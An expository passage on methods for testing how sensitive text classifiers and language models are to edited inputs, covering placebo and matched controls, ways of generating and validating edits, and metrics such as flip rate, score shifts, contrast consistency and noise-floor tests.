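Every edit changes more than the tester intends. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the gender, but it also changes the tokens and how common the phrase is in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues call this a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. To judge the effect of the intended change, the tester needs to know how much an arbitrary edit changes the output.

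A placebo edit provides that baseline because it changes neither the target nor the nuisance attribute. Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model, 919 medical exam questions. When they swapped the patient's gender, 14.9% of its answers changed. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, 14.1% changed, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without the placebo edit, the 14.9% would have looked like gender bias.

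The placebo should also be about as large as the edit it controls for, because a placebo that is too small makes the edit look too powerful, and one that is too large can hide the edit's effect. In a further test, Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical cases with between 5% and 60% of the tokens changed, and gave them to a small Llama 3.1 model from 2024. The share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question about treatment and from 5% to 13% on another. Each increase amounts to only eight cases, but both are in the expected direction.

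To match edit sizes, Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that the targeted edit changed in each text, then asked a language model for a paraphrase that changed the same share to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest paraphrase that did not exceed the target. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) matches sizes more simply, by rewriting one, two or three sentences in both harmful and harmless edits. Klein's placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, were smaller than the human rewrites of his restaurant reviews, and he notes that they are not a fair baseline there.

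When a language model's output is partly random, running the unchanged text several times is useful for measuring that variation, but it does not replace a placebo. In another of Yang and colleagues' analyses, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the output by more than the random variation, but only two of those 14 also changed it by more than the matched paraphrase did.

A placebo can also fail. If a paraphrase of a medical case changes its emphasis, the model may be right to change its answer, and the baseline becomes too high. A targeted edit may then have an effect even if the change it produces does not exceed the baseline.

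Two more controls test whether the procedure works. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", which should change many answers. The answer changed in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for a larger one. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older, asked the same question, and found almost no difference from the paraphrase baseline.

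Rewriting by a language model needs a control for the editor's own habits. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that a model told to change only the sentiment of a text also corrected its typing errors. They therefore compared two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. Let Re(x, w) be a rewrite of text x that gives an attribute the value w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a text that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

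δ = f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0))

The model removes the attribute and then puts it back. Both texts in the comparison now have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out.

Reber and colleagues developed the method for reward models, which score the quality of a language model's responses. It assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. The second assumption is doubtful for a classifier's probabilities near 0 or 1, where the score has little room to move, so the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), may be a better scale.

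### Ways of making the edits

| Method | Control over the change | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writing | High | Hours of skilled work | Narrow range, writers' habits |
| Templates | Very high | Low once written | Artificial, repetitive texts |
| Parse rules | High for simple sentences | Programming, then almost nothing | Wrong parses, clumsy grammar |
| Masked language model | One slot at a time | Low | Fluent words with the wrong meaning |
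| Back-translation | Low | Two translations per text | Drift in meaning, little or no change |
| Rewriting by a current language model | Depends on the instructions and checks | Several model calls per text | Unrequested improvements, changed strength |

For many datasets, Gardner and colleagues estimate that experts can write about 1,000 good test items in roughly a person-week. Programs are much faster. The edits in Tran's library that use no model take about 24 microseconds each and always give the same result for the same text and settings. Programs can also use parse rules to identify the subject, verb and object and rearrange them, but these edits go wrong when the parser misreads a long sentence.

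A masked language model predicts a missing word. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", CheckList's model returns "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", but also "regret". All four are fluent, so a person has to sort them by meaning before using them. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and the tester cannot control how much the text changes. Tran notes that it drifts more when the other language is more distant from the original.

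Current language models can make edits that the older methods cannot. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives the example of changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" in a product review, where no single word in the original phrase has a suitable antonym. The paper's method rewrites only the phrase that carries the opinion and leaves the surrounding text unchanged.

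Klein applied a similar restriction. His editing model returned a list of phrases and replacements, and a program made exactly those replacements, so the model could not change the rest of the text. The model could also decline an edit. Automatic checks rejected texts in which more than 35% of the words had changed or the length had changed too much. The model could still choose a poor replacement, as when it replaced "one-of-a-kind" with the weaker "not ordinary".

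*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* let the editor rewrite whole texts but told it to preserve even awkward phrasing. The final text had to have 0.75 to 1.30 times as many words as the original. A second model checked each rewrite, and the editor could correct a failed one once, so a single edit could need four model calls.

A more capable model does not necessarily make better edits. *GENIE* (2026) used a small model on the grounds that stronger ones are unsuitable for minimal edits. It required each edit to give the target feature its intended value and leave other features unchanged. Edits to a story's plot, social atmosphere or perspective also altered other features, which suggests that no editor could change these attributes in isolation.

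Programs are sufficient for typing errors and spacing, while phrase replacement by a language model works well for natural-sounding rewording. Label-changing edits are easier to automate than they were in 2020, because current models can do many of the classification tasks themselves. But if the editor and the classifier are closely related models, they may make the same errors on idioms, so people should still write some of the label-changing edits.

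### Random edits and searches for the worst one

A tester can draw edits at random and report how often the classifier's prediction changes, or search through many edits of each text until one changes it. The two failure rates are not comparable, because the search counts a text as a failure if any of the edits tried changes the prediction. Suppose each text has 50 possible edits that preserve its correct label, and each edit has an independent 2% chance of changing the prediction. A random edit then changes the prediction for 2% of texts, but a search through all 50 succeeds for about 64% of them, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

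The random rate better estimates the effect of ordinary variation, provided that the edits resemble it. A search is useful for finding faults to repair, but its result depends on how many edits it tries, so the tester has to report that number. A search also tends to find bad edits. If a few of the 50 change the meaning by accident, a sound classifier will respond to them, and the search will count those responses as failures.

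### The text and the instructions

A language model used as a classifier receives both the text to be classified and a prompt with instructions for classifying it. Cho and colleagues write this input as a pair ⟨i, p⟩ of text i and prompt p, and change only the text. Zhang and colleagues also keep the prompt fixed.

Editing the text being classified imitates differences in how customers write, which the developer does not control. Editing the instructions shows whether the result depends on how the developer described the task. Both are worth testing, but separately, because if the tester rewords a complaint and the instructions together, nobody can tell which edit changed the output. An automatic edit applied to the whole input can cause the same problem by accident, for example by replacing a label's name in the instructions with a synonym.

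### A worked example: refund requests

Suppose a shop wants to test a classifier that finds refund requests. The shop defines a refund request as a message in which the writer asks the company to return money already paid. The original message, "I want a refund because the kettle arrived broken", meets the definition.

| | Edited message | Expected label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I want a refudn because the kettle arrived broken. | Refund request | Readers still recognise the word |
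| 2 | I want a refund because the toaster arrived broken. | Refund request | The product does not matter (placebo) |
| 3 | Because the kettle arrived broken, I want a refund. | Refund request | Same words, different clause order |
| 4 | I want my money back because the kettle arrived broken. | Refund request | Same request without the word "refund" |
| 5 | I want a refund because the kettle arrived broken. I bought it in May. | Refund request | The date may affect the company's answer but does not withdraw the request |
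| 6 | I got a refund because the kettle arrived broken. | Not a refund request | The writer reports a past refund |
| 7 | I want a replacement because the kettle arrived broken. | Not a refund request | The writer asks for goods, not money |
| 8 | I don't want a refund, although the kettle arrived broken. | Not a refund request | The writer declines a refund |

Edit 8 replaces "because" to avoid ambiguity. "I don't want a refund because the kettle arrived broken" could mean that the writer wants a refund for another reason, so its correct label would be uncertain.

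A classifier that looks only for the word "refund" would pass edits 2, 3, 5 and 7. It would fail edits 1 and 4, which keep the request but not the correctly spelled keyword, and edits 6 and 8, which keep the keyword but not the request. Edits 6 and 7 each change one word and should change the label, but only edit 6 exposes the classifier's reliance on the keyword, because edit 7 removes the keyword along with the request.

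Edit 2 also replaces one word, so it is a matched control for edits 6 and 7. If the classifier often changes its label when "kettle" becomes "toaster", a change after edit 6 is weak evidence that it responds to the meaning of "got". Edit 4 replaces a longer phrase, so it needs a control that changes more words, such as replacing "arrived broken" with "came damaged".

The shop should apply each type of edit to a random sample of real messages, skipping any message the edit does not fit. It should also turn some messages that are not refund requests into requests, for example by changing "I got a refund" to "I want a refund". Otherwise every label-changing edit would remove a request, and a classifier that tends to label any edited message "not a refund request" would look better than it is.

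## Checking that the edits did what was intended

A tester can check eight edits of one refund request by reading them, but when a program generates ten thousand, most testers trust its rules or an automatic filter. That trust is often misplaced. Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' work.

Checking whether an edit kept a text's meaning can give a different answer from checking whether it kept the true label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a task that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example of the opposite. Their premise calls the weather great and proposes going out for fun, and the hypothesis proposes outdoor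 activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" changes the meaning of the premise, but it still entails the hypothesis, so the inference label stays the same. Most studies have asked people about meaning, even though a perturbation test depends on the label.

### What people make of synonym swaps

The best-studied edits come from programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced one of these programs, TextFooler, and included a small human check of its edits. For each of two tasks, two native English speakers compared edited versions of 100 sentences with the originals and marked each pair as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Chen and colleagues relied on this check and a similar one when they wrote in 2022 that such edits usually preserve the meaning and label.

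Morris and colleagues objected to asking people whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes if the texts share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. In their own study, ten crowd workers saw each pair of texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of a second program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. In one of TextFooler's edits, a film that was "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier switched from negative to positive, which is hard to call a mistake because the edit had changed the meaning.

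In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate individual word substitutions in context, 100 from each of four attack programs, on a seven-point scale. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning, and the percentages for the other three programs were lower.

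Most edited texts contain several substitutions. If each one preserves the meaning with probability 0.24, independently of the others, a text with three substitutions keeps its meaning with probability 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues averaged such figures over the actual numbers of substitutions and estimated that 96% to 99% of the edited texts did not preserve the meaning. They acknowledge that substitutions in one text are not independent, but argue that the true share is, if anything, higher. The standard is also strict, because a single poor substitution makes the whole text invalid.

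Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, also asked about the label. They showed 378 people single reviews, some edited and some not, and asked whether each was positive or negative. At this stage nobody saw both versions of the same review. People gave the original label to 71.86% of the edited reviews and 88.78% of the unedited ones. The study covered nine programs, including the four that Hauser and colleagues tested.

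| Program | Single substitutions rated as preserving meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Edited reviews given the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The programs rank in the same order on both measures, but their scores on the two measures are far apart. TextFooler's substitutions usually damaged the meaning, yet people labelled its edited reviews almost as accurately as unedited ones. A review usually contains several signs of its sentiment, so readers can still recognise the sentiment after a few poor substitutions. The two studies used partly different texts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

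The 28% of edited reviews that people labelled differently is not the share whose true label changed, because people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unedited reviews. Suppose a share e of the edits reversed the label, and people were as accurate on edited reviews as on unedited ones. Then

0.7186 = (1 − e) × 0.8878 + e × (1 − 0.8878)

which gives e ≈ 22%. Suppose instead that the bad edits made reviews so unclear that people had to guess. Replacing the last factor with 0.5 gives about 44%. The second account fits BAE well, since 55% is close to guessing. Forcing a choice between "positive" and "negative" hides the difference, so raters should also have a "cannot tell" option.

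Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether people gave the original label, so limiting the number of changed words would not have preserved the labels. Reviews with more altered words were, however, less clear.

### Why automatic filters let bad edits through

Programs that replace words with synonyms often pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee studied one such program, PWWS, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022). PWWS takes its synonyms from the WordNet database. In "I highly recommend it", the right synonym is "commend", but WordNet also lists "urge" for another sense of "recommend", and PWWS draws on both lists. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news texts, 20.2% got a synonym for the sense used in the text and 75.4% got one for a different sense.

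Chiang and Lee used software to identify the senses, and WordNet draws fine distinctions between them, so some of the mismatched words may still have fitted. But the human ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues also suggest that the replacements fit poorly in context. PWWS replacements averaged 3.83 out of 7 when people saw only the two words, and 2.70 when they saw the surrounding text.

Many programs filter their edits by comparing sentence embeddings. Chiang and Lee tested these filters with substitutions they knew to be wrong. When they replaced up to ten words of a text with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, while filters often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Chiang and Lee also tested a popular grammar checker by introducing an average of 4.37 verb form errors into each of 1,039 grammatical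 texts. The checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

A stricter filter removes more bad edits, but it also removes good ones. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that its edits kept the meaning. The share of texts on which TextFooler could change a BERT classifier's label then fell from more than 80% to less than 20%, so much of the classifier's apparent weakness had come from bad edits. But Hauser and colleagues point out that these thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people accept. The lower figure therefore describes a narrower set of edits, and the classifier might do worse on the good edits that the filter removed.

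### Checks on newer edits

Recent checks of simpler edits and model-written paraphrases give much better results. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typing errors, spacing changes, added context and paraphrases to questions from standard benchmarks. They counted an edit as valid if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed no information needed to find it. A language model judged samples of every type of edit. For the riskiest word-level edits, such as deleting common words, three experts also judged 35 samples per benchmark and edit type. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the necessary information.

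The difference between 1% valid and nearly 100% does not mean that edits improved. Romanou and colleagues checked whether a question still had the same answer, which is much closer to checking the label than the meaning. They also did not search for edits that changed the output. One weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and judged them, so it may have missed its own errors.

Edits meant to introduce an error need checking too. For *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a language model and a human expert each wrote increasingly incorrect versions of answers to 20 questions. Evaluators who didn't know which versions were the model's rated 85% of the pairs as ties. This is encouraging, but a tie shows only that the two versions were of similar quality, and both could have been more or less wrong than intended.

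Tran tested whether the edits in IBM's perturber library keep the meaning of the text. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged 313 pairs of original and edited texts, three times each. It rated the meaning as unchanged in every formatting edit and in 74% of word-level edits. The average was 67% for all edits meant to keep the meaning and 15% for a negative control of edits known to change the content. This suggests that the judge can distinguish large changes of content from mostly harmless ones. But all the pairs came from six short texts, so the rates for individual families of edits are rough.

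A judge's rate could also be high because the edits hardly changed anything. To rule this out, Tran measured edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters that differ between two texts. The median ranged from 0.13 for the character edits to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts had clearly changed.

Tran chose edit distance over embedding similarity because he wanted a measure independent of the judge. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, so it largely repeated them. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37, which Tran calls nearly independent. That overstates its independence, because the judge was still less likely to answer "same" when more of the text had changed. A better argument for edit distance is that it ignores meaning, so it cannot share the judge's mistakes about meaning.

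For the same reason, it cannot reveal those mistakes. One of Tran's published examples of a successful edit turns "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The table cuts off the rest, but the first question asks for the name of a city and the second asks for a reason. The judge marked them as having the same meaning. When the edit distance is also large, this error makes a failed edit look especially good.

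### How bad edits distort the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of original and edited pairs on which the predicted label changes. Suppose a test uses edits that should preserve the label, but a share e of them actually change it. Let v be the classifier's flip rate on the valid edits and w its flip rate on the invalid ones. The tester observes

F = (1 − e) × v + e × w

If there are two classes and 15% of the edits are invalid, a perfect classifier has v = 0 and w = 1, so its observed flip rate is 15%. A constant classifier has a flip rate of zero. Invalid edits therefore make insensitive classifiers look better, and they can reverse the ranking of two ordinary classifiers, as they do for A and B.

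| Classifier | Flips on valid edits (v) | Flips on invalid edits (w) | Observed flip rate (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 2% | 90% | 15.2% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 11.5% |

Classifier A is better on both kinds of edit, but B looks more stable.

Solving the formula for the flip rate on valid edits gives v = (F − e × w) / (1 − e). Knowing F and e is often not enough to determine v. If F is 20% and e is 15%, v could be anywhere from 5.9% (if the classifier flips on every invalid edit) to 23.5% (if it flips on none). The tester has to find some of the invalid edits and measure w on them.

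The human studies of synonym swaps looked only at edits that had already changed a classifier's label. Among such edits, the invalid share is e × w / F, which is 89% for classifier A and 26% for classifier B, although both received the same edits. For a perfect classifier it is 100%. A better classifier has a larger share of apparent failures caused by bad edits, so the shares in those studies do not apply to edits drawn at random.

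When edits are meant to change the label, the bias is in the opposite direction. If 15% of the edits fail to do so, a perfect classifier changes its label on 85% of the edits, while a classifier that changes its label after any edit scores 100%.

### A protocol for checking edits

Testers should start checking the edits before running the classifier on them. They should draw a separate random sample from each type of edit, because a combined figure can hide a high share of invalid edits in one type. If 15% of the edits of one type are invalid, a sample of 200 will usually estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

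Raters first label texts one at a time, using the task's definition. They see edited and original texts in random order, never see both versions of the same text, and can answer "cannot tell". Their labels for the originals show how often people disagree with the recorded label when the text has not been edited.

Other raters then see the pairs and answer separate questions about meaning and fluency. They should not know which text was edited or what the edit was meant to change. Klein followed this rule with his language-model judges. The annotators in *Time to REFLECT* (2026) instead saw the intended error, its definition and the marked differences, then chose "valid", "invalid" or "ambiguous". This helps confirm that an edit introduced a specific error, but it also shows annotators which answer the editor hoped for, so it should come after the blind ratings.

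To check how reliable the raters are, whether they are people or language models, the tester can mix in some pairs with a known fault, such as a missing "not", and some known to be sound. Morris and colleagues recommend easy pairs like these for identifying careless workers. Harder pairs, such as one with a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, test whether careful raters notice subtle faults.

The results also allow a correction. Suppose a judge rejects a share s of the bad edits and a share r of the good ones. Its overall rejection rate is R = e × s + (1 − e) × r, so

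e = (R − r) / (s − r)

If the judge catches 80% of bad edits, wrongly rejects 10% of good ones and rejects 20.5% overall, then 15% of the edits are bad. About 4% of the accepted edits are still bad. These estimates are reliable only if the planted errors used to measure the judge's catch rate are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

At least two raters should judge each item, and the tester should report their agreement corrected for chance. If two raters each answer "valid" 85% of the time at random, they will agree on 74.5% of items. Agreement of 80% is therefore poor, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.22. Agreement on meaning is often low. In the study by Morris and colleagues, the most popular of the five answers got only about five of ten votes on average, and Klein's two judges agreed only poorly to moderately. If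 a program can check a property exactly, the tester should use it instead of raters. Klein switched to a word list for detecting negation after his judges missed real changes in a pilot.

Finally, the tester reports the flip rate on all edits as well as on the accepted ones, because filters also remove good edits. For Klein's restaurant reviews, human labels showed that the edits to food sentiment had left service sentiment unchanged. His two judges still accepted only 41% of those edits, partly because they also rejected edits for poor fluency or other changes in meaning. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) uses five checks to choose the edits for its main analysis, but also shows the edits that failed.

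Klein therefore repeated his analysis on all the edits, and the classifiers' ranking stayed broadly the same. If the two results differ, for example with a flip rate of 12% on all edits and 4% on the accepted ones, the tester should read the rejected edits that caused flips. Some will have changed the text's true label, but others may be sound edits that are hard for the classifier to handle.

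## Measuring sensitivity

Once the edits have passed their checks, the tester runs the classifier on each pair of original and edited texts and records both outputs. The tester can reduce these results to a single number in several ways, which can rank the same classifiers differently.

In the formulas below, N is the number of pairs, xᵢ is the i-th original and xᵢ′ is its edited version. f is the classifier's score and ŷ is its predicted label. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Any invalid edits left in the list distort these measures as well as the flip rate.

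### Flip rate and accuracy change

The formula for the flip rate is

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ′) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ)]

The flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted label changes after an edit, needs no true labels, but it doesn't measure how far the scores moved or whether the original predictions were correct. If the originals are labelled, the tester can calculate the flip rate separately for texts the classifier got right and texts it got wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2023) makes this split in an experiment on how often language models change an answer when a user challenges it.

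The accuracy change is the accuracy on the edited texts minus the accuracy on the originals. If an edit preserves the true label, it can break a right answer or repair a wrong one, so

accuracy change = (repaired − broken) / N

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an edit makes 50 of the correct labels wrong and 50 of the wrong labels correct. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the flip rate is 10%. The classifier flips on 5.6% of the texts it originally had right and on half of those it had wrong.

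Cancellation of this kind is common. Tran mentions an edit that swaps easily confused words, which left accuracy nearly unchanged on every language model tested even though it changed around fifty answers on each. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the share of answers that changed under paraphrase was often several times larger than the change in accuracy.

The same arithmetic applies when the model changes instead of the text. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

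With two labels, every flip either breaks a correct prediction or repairs a wrong one. With three or more, the classifier can also switch from one wrong label to another, which adds to the flip rate without affecting accuracy.

Accuracy also limits how high the flip rate can go. If an edit preserves the true label, two different outputs cannot both be right, so every flip involves at least one error. A classifier that is 95% accurate on both the original and the edited texts can have a flip rate of at most 10%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) studies how language models respond when the options of a multiple-choice question change order. It finds that more accurate models flip less even where this limit has no effect (a rank correlation of −0.88). A low flip rate may therefore reflect little more than high accuracy. It may also occur because the classifier gives every text the same label.

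If one label is rare, the flip rate can look small because most texts are never near the threshold. This is typical of guard models, which judge whether a prompt or response is safe. Suppose a guard model flags 20 of 1,000 messages before an edit and 20 after, but only 10 are flagged both times. The flip rate is 2%, although half of the messages flagged before the edit are no longer flagged.

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) uses a measure that avoids this problem. If A is the set of texts flagged before the edit and B the set flagged after it, the label distance is

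label distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the example, 10 messages are in both sets and 30 are in at least one, so the distance is 67%. Messages that the guard model never flags don't affect the distance.

### Score shifts and the threshold

If the classifier returns a score, the tester can measure how far it moves:

signed shift = (1/N) Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) )

absolute shift = (1/N) Σᵢ | f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) |

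The signed shift shows whether an edit pushes scores in one direction, but increases and decreases cancel out. The absolute shift measures the size of the changes regardless of direction. If an edit raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the signed shift is zero and the absolute shift is 0.2.

Klein found a difference of this kind in probes for service sentiment in restaurant reviews. He trained the probes on data in which food and service sentiment were uncorrelated, then edited only the food sentiment. For one of his two language models, the median signed shift was 0.07, while the median absolute shift was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, although those edits were smaller. The food edits changed the scores of individual reviews, but not consistently in the direction of the food sentiment.

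Two of Klein's choices are useful in other tests. First, he divided each shift by the average gap between the scores of the two classes, so a value of 1 means that the edit moved the score as far as a change of class would. Testers need a step like this to compare a probe whose scores run from −40 to 40 with a classifier that returns probabilities. The result is unstable for weak classifiers, because their gap is close to zero. Second, he set the sign of each shift by the direction of the edit. If a test contains edits from good food to bad and from bad food to good, the scores of a classifier that relies on food sentiment will rise for one group and fall for the other, and a plain average would hide the reliance.

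An edit flips a text's label only if it moves the score across the threshold. Suppose an edit lowers every score by 0.05 in two classifiers, and both use a threshold of 0.5. Only texts that scored between 0.50 and 0.55 flip. If the first classifier has 20 such texts in 1,000 and the second has 200, their flip rates are 2% and 20%, even though the edit shifted every score by the same amount.

The developer could also lower the second classifier's flip rate by moving the threshold to a value that few scores are near, but the classifier would still respond just as strongly to the edit. The flip rate at the threshold in use is still the right figure for predicting how many decisions will change. To compare how strongly two classifiers respond to an edit, the tester also needs the score shifts.

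### Several edits of the same text

When each text has k edited versions, some testers report the share of texts with at least one flip. If each edit has an independent chance p of causing a flip, this share is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each edit independently has a 5% chance of flipping the predicted label, and 10 edits are tested on each text, about 40% of texts will have at least one flip. A report that "40% of texts are unstable" and a report that "5% of edits cause a flip" can therefore describe the same results.

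Flips are rarely independent, because some texts are harder than others. With ten edits and an average flip rate of 5%, the share of texts that flip at least once can range from 5%, if the same texts flip under every edit, to 50%, if no text flips more than once. Reporting this share alongside the average flip rate shows whether the flips are concentrated in a few texts.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, took this approach as far as it can go. They considered every word in the classifier's vocabulary, about 30,000 words, and tried each one in every position of every text that the classifier had labelled correctly. For a word w, they defined

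κ(w) = the share of texts whose label flips when w replaces some word in the text

ρ = the share of text–word pairs for which no position produces a flip

ρ is therefore 1 minus the average of κ over all words. For an older BERT classifier that sorted news articles by topic, ρ was 90.9%. That still leaves an average of about 2,700 words per text, or 9.1% of a 30,000-word vocabulary, that could flip the label. Xu and colleagues searched for a single replacement that flipped the label and kept the text similar to the original, and they found one for 82.7% of the correctly labelled test texts.

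Neither κ nor ρ distinguishes replacements that change the true label from those that preserve it. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review counts as a flip, although the true label has changed, so a perfect classifier would not have a ρ of 100%. The replacements found by the search changed the true label less often, and human raters judged that 87% of those in the news articles had preserved it. The measures are also slow to compute. The exact calculation for the news classifier took 197 hours on a graphics processor.

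For contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues define contrast consistency. A classifier passes a set only if it labels every member correctly. Over M sets, where set Sⱼ contains texts x with true labels y,

contrast consistency = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ŷ(x) = y for every (x, y) in Sⱼ]

A classifier that always outputs the same label scores zero on any set that contains two different true labels, and one that changes its output when the true label stays the same also fails. The measure therefore detects both insensitivity and oversensitivity, but it does not show which caused a failure. The score also depends on the size of the sets. A classifier that is right on 90% of texts, with independent errors, would pass 81% of sets of two but only 66% of sets of four.

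### Why both rates are needed

In a hypothetical test, three sentiment classifiers with two labels classify every original text correctly. The tester then applies 1,000 label-preserving and 1,000 label-changing edits. There are only two labels, so any prediction that changes after a label-changing edit changes to the correct label.

| Classifier | Outputs that change after label-preserving edits | Outputs that change after label-changing edits | Difference |
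|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 90% | 86 points |
| B | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A tester who used only label-preserving edits would rank C first and A last. Adding the second column shows that C did not respond to any edit and that B missed four out of five label-changing edits. Using only label-changing edits would also be misleading, because a classifier that changed its output after every edit would score 100%.

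The difference between the rates measures how well the classifier tells the two kinds of edit apart. It is zero for C, and it would also be zero for a classifier that changed its output on half of all edits regardless of kind. In this example, accuracy on an equal mix of the two kinds of edited text is (1 + difference) / 2, which gives 93% for A, 59.5% for B and 50% for C.

Still, the difference cannot replace the two rates. A classifier with rates of 14% and 100% has the same 86-point difference as A, but its users would see far more needless changes. Which classifier is better depends on how often each kind of variation occurs in use and how harmful each error is. If only 1% of the variation changes the true label and all errors are equally harmful, A is wrong on about 4.1% of edited texts, B on 1.8% and C, the constant classifier, on 1%. A has a lower error rate than B once label-changing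 variation makes up more than about 4% of the total.

The two sets of edits should also be similar in size. If the label-changing edits rewrite whole sentences and the label-preserving edits fix a comma, a classifier that responds to the amount of changed text will show a large difference even if its output doesn't depend on the text's meaning. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), which tests models that score reasoning steps, subtracts the response to "inert" edits from the response to "necessary" ones, and calculates the result both with and without matching the pairs by score.

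*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) gives an example where one rate alone would have been misleading. The models score how well a caption fits an image. Lee measured the average absolute change in that score after a paraphrase, and how often the original caption outscored one with a wrong object, colour or number. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and SigLIP large looked about equally stable under paraphrase, with average changes of 0.010 and 0.013. But OpenCLIP scored the correct caption higher 91% of the time and SigLIP only 54%, which is close to chance.

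### The noise floor

A prompted language model can give different answers to the same text, so some flips would occur without any edit. The tester can estimate this rate by running each original twice and counting the disagreements. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordering the answer options changed the answers of closed commercial models about as often as repeating the question in the same order. Only one model, GPT-6 Luna, changed its answers clearly more often after reordering. Without the repeated runs, most of the random changes would have looked like sensitivity to order.

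Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran the same check on a whole procedure for testing whether further training changes a model's behaviour. Each version of each model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two runs was zero. On one group of questions, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. If it had excluded zero for ten, the intervals would have been too narrow. Kaplan also found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running the same unmodified model, so the two runs should use the same server as the real comparison.

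An edit's effect can be measured by running both versions of the text many times and comparing how often each label appears. Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate is less reliable and can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a model labels a text positive in 60% of runs and the edited version positive in 90%. The noise floor, the rate at which two runs on the original disagree, is 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The flip rate between the original and the edited text is only 42% (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9). The edit had a strong effect, but the subtraction gives −6 points because the edit also made the model more consistent.

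Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn that comparison into a formal test. Their null hypothesis is that the model's outputs have the same distribution for the original and the edited text. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model k times on the original and k times on the edited text.
2. Calculate how similar the outputs for the original are to one another, and how similar they are to the outputs for the edited text.
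3. Measure the gap between those two sets of similarities.
4. Pool all 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the gap again. Repeat this B times.
5. If c of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c) / (1 + B).

Rauba and colleagues designed the test for free text and measured similarity with embeddings. For a classifier that returns only labels, the tester can compare how often each label appears. Suppose a model labels the original positive in 9 of 10 runs and the edited text positive in 5 of 10. About 14% of random splits of these 20 labels into two groups of ten produce a gap at least that large, so ten runs per version are too few to establish an effect on this one text. Pooling evidence over many texts is usually a better use of the same number of runs.

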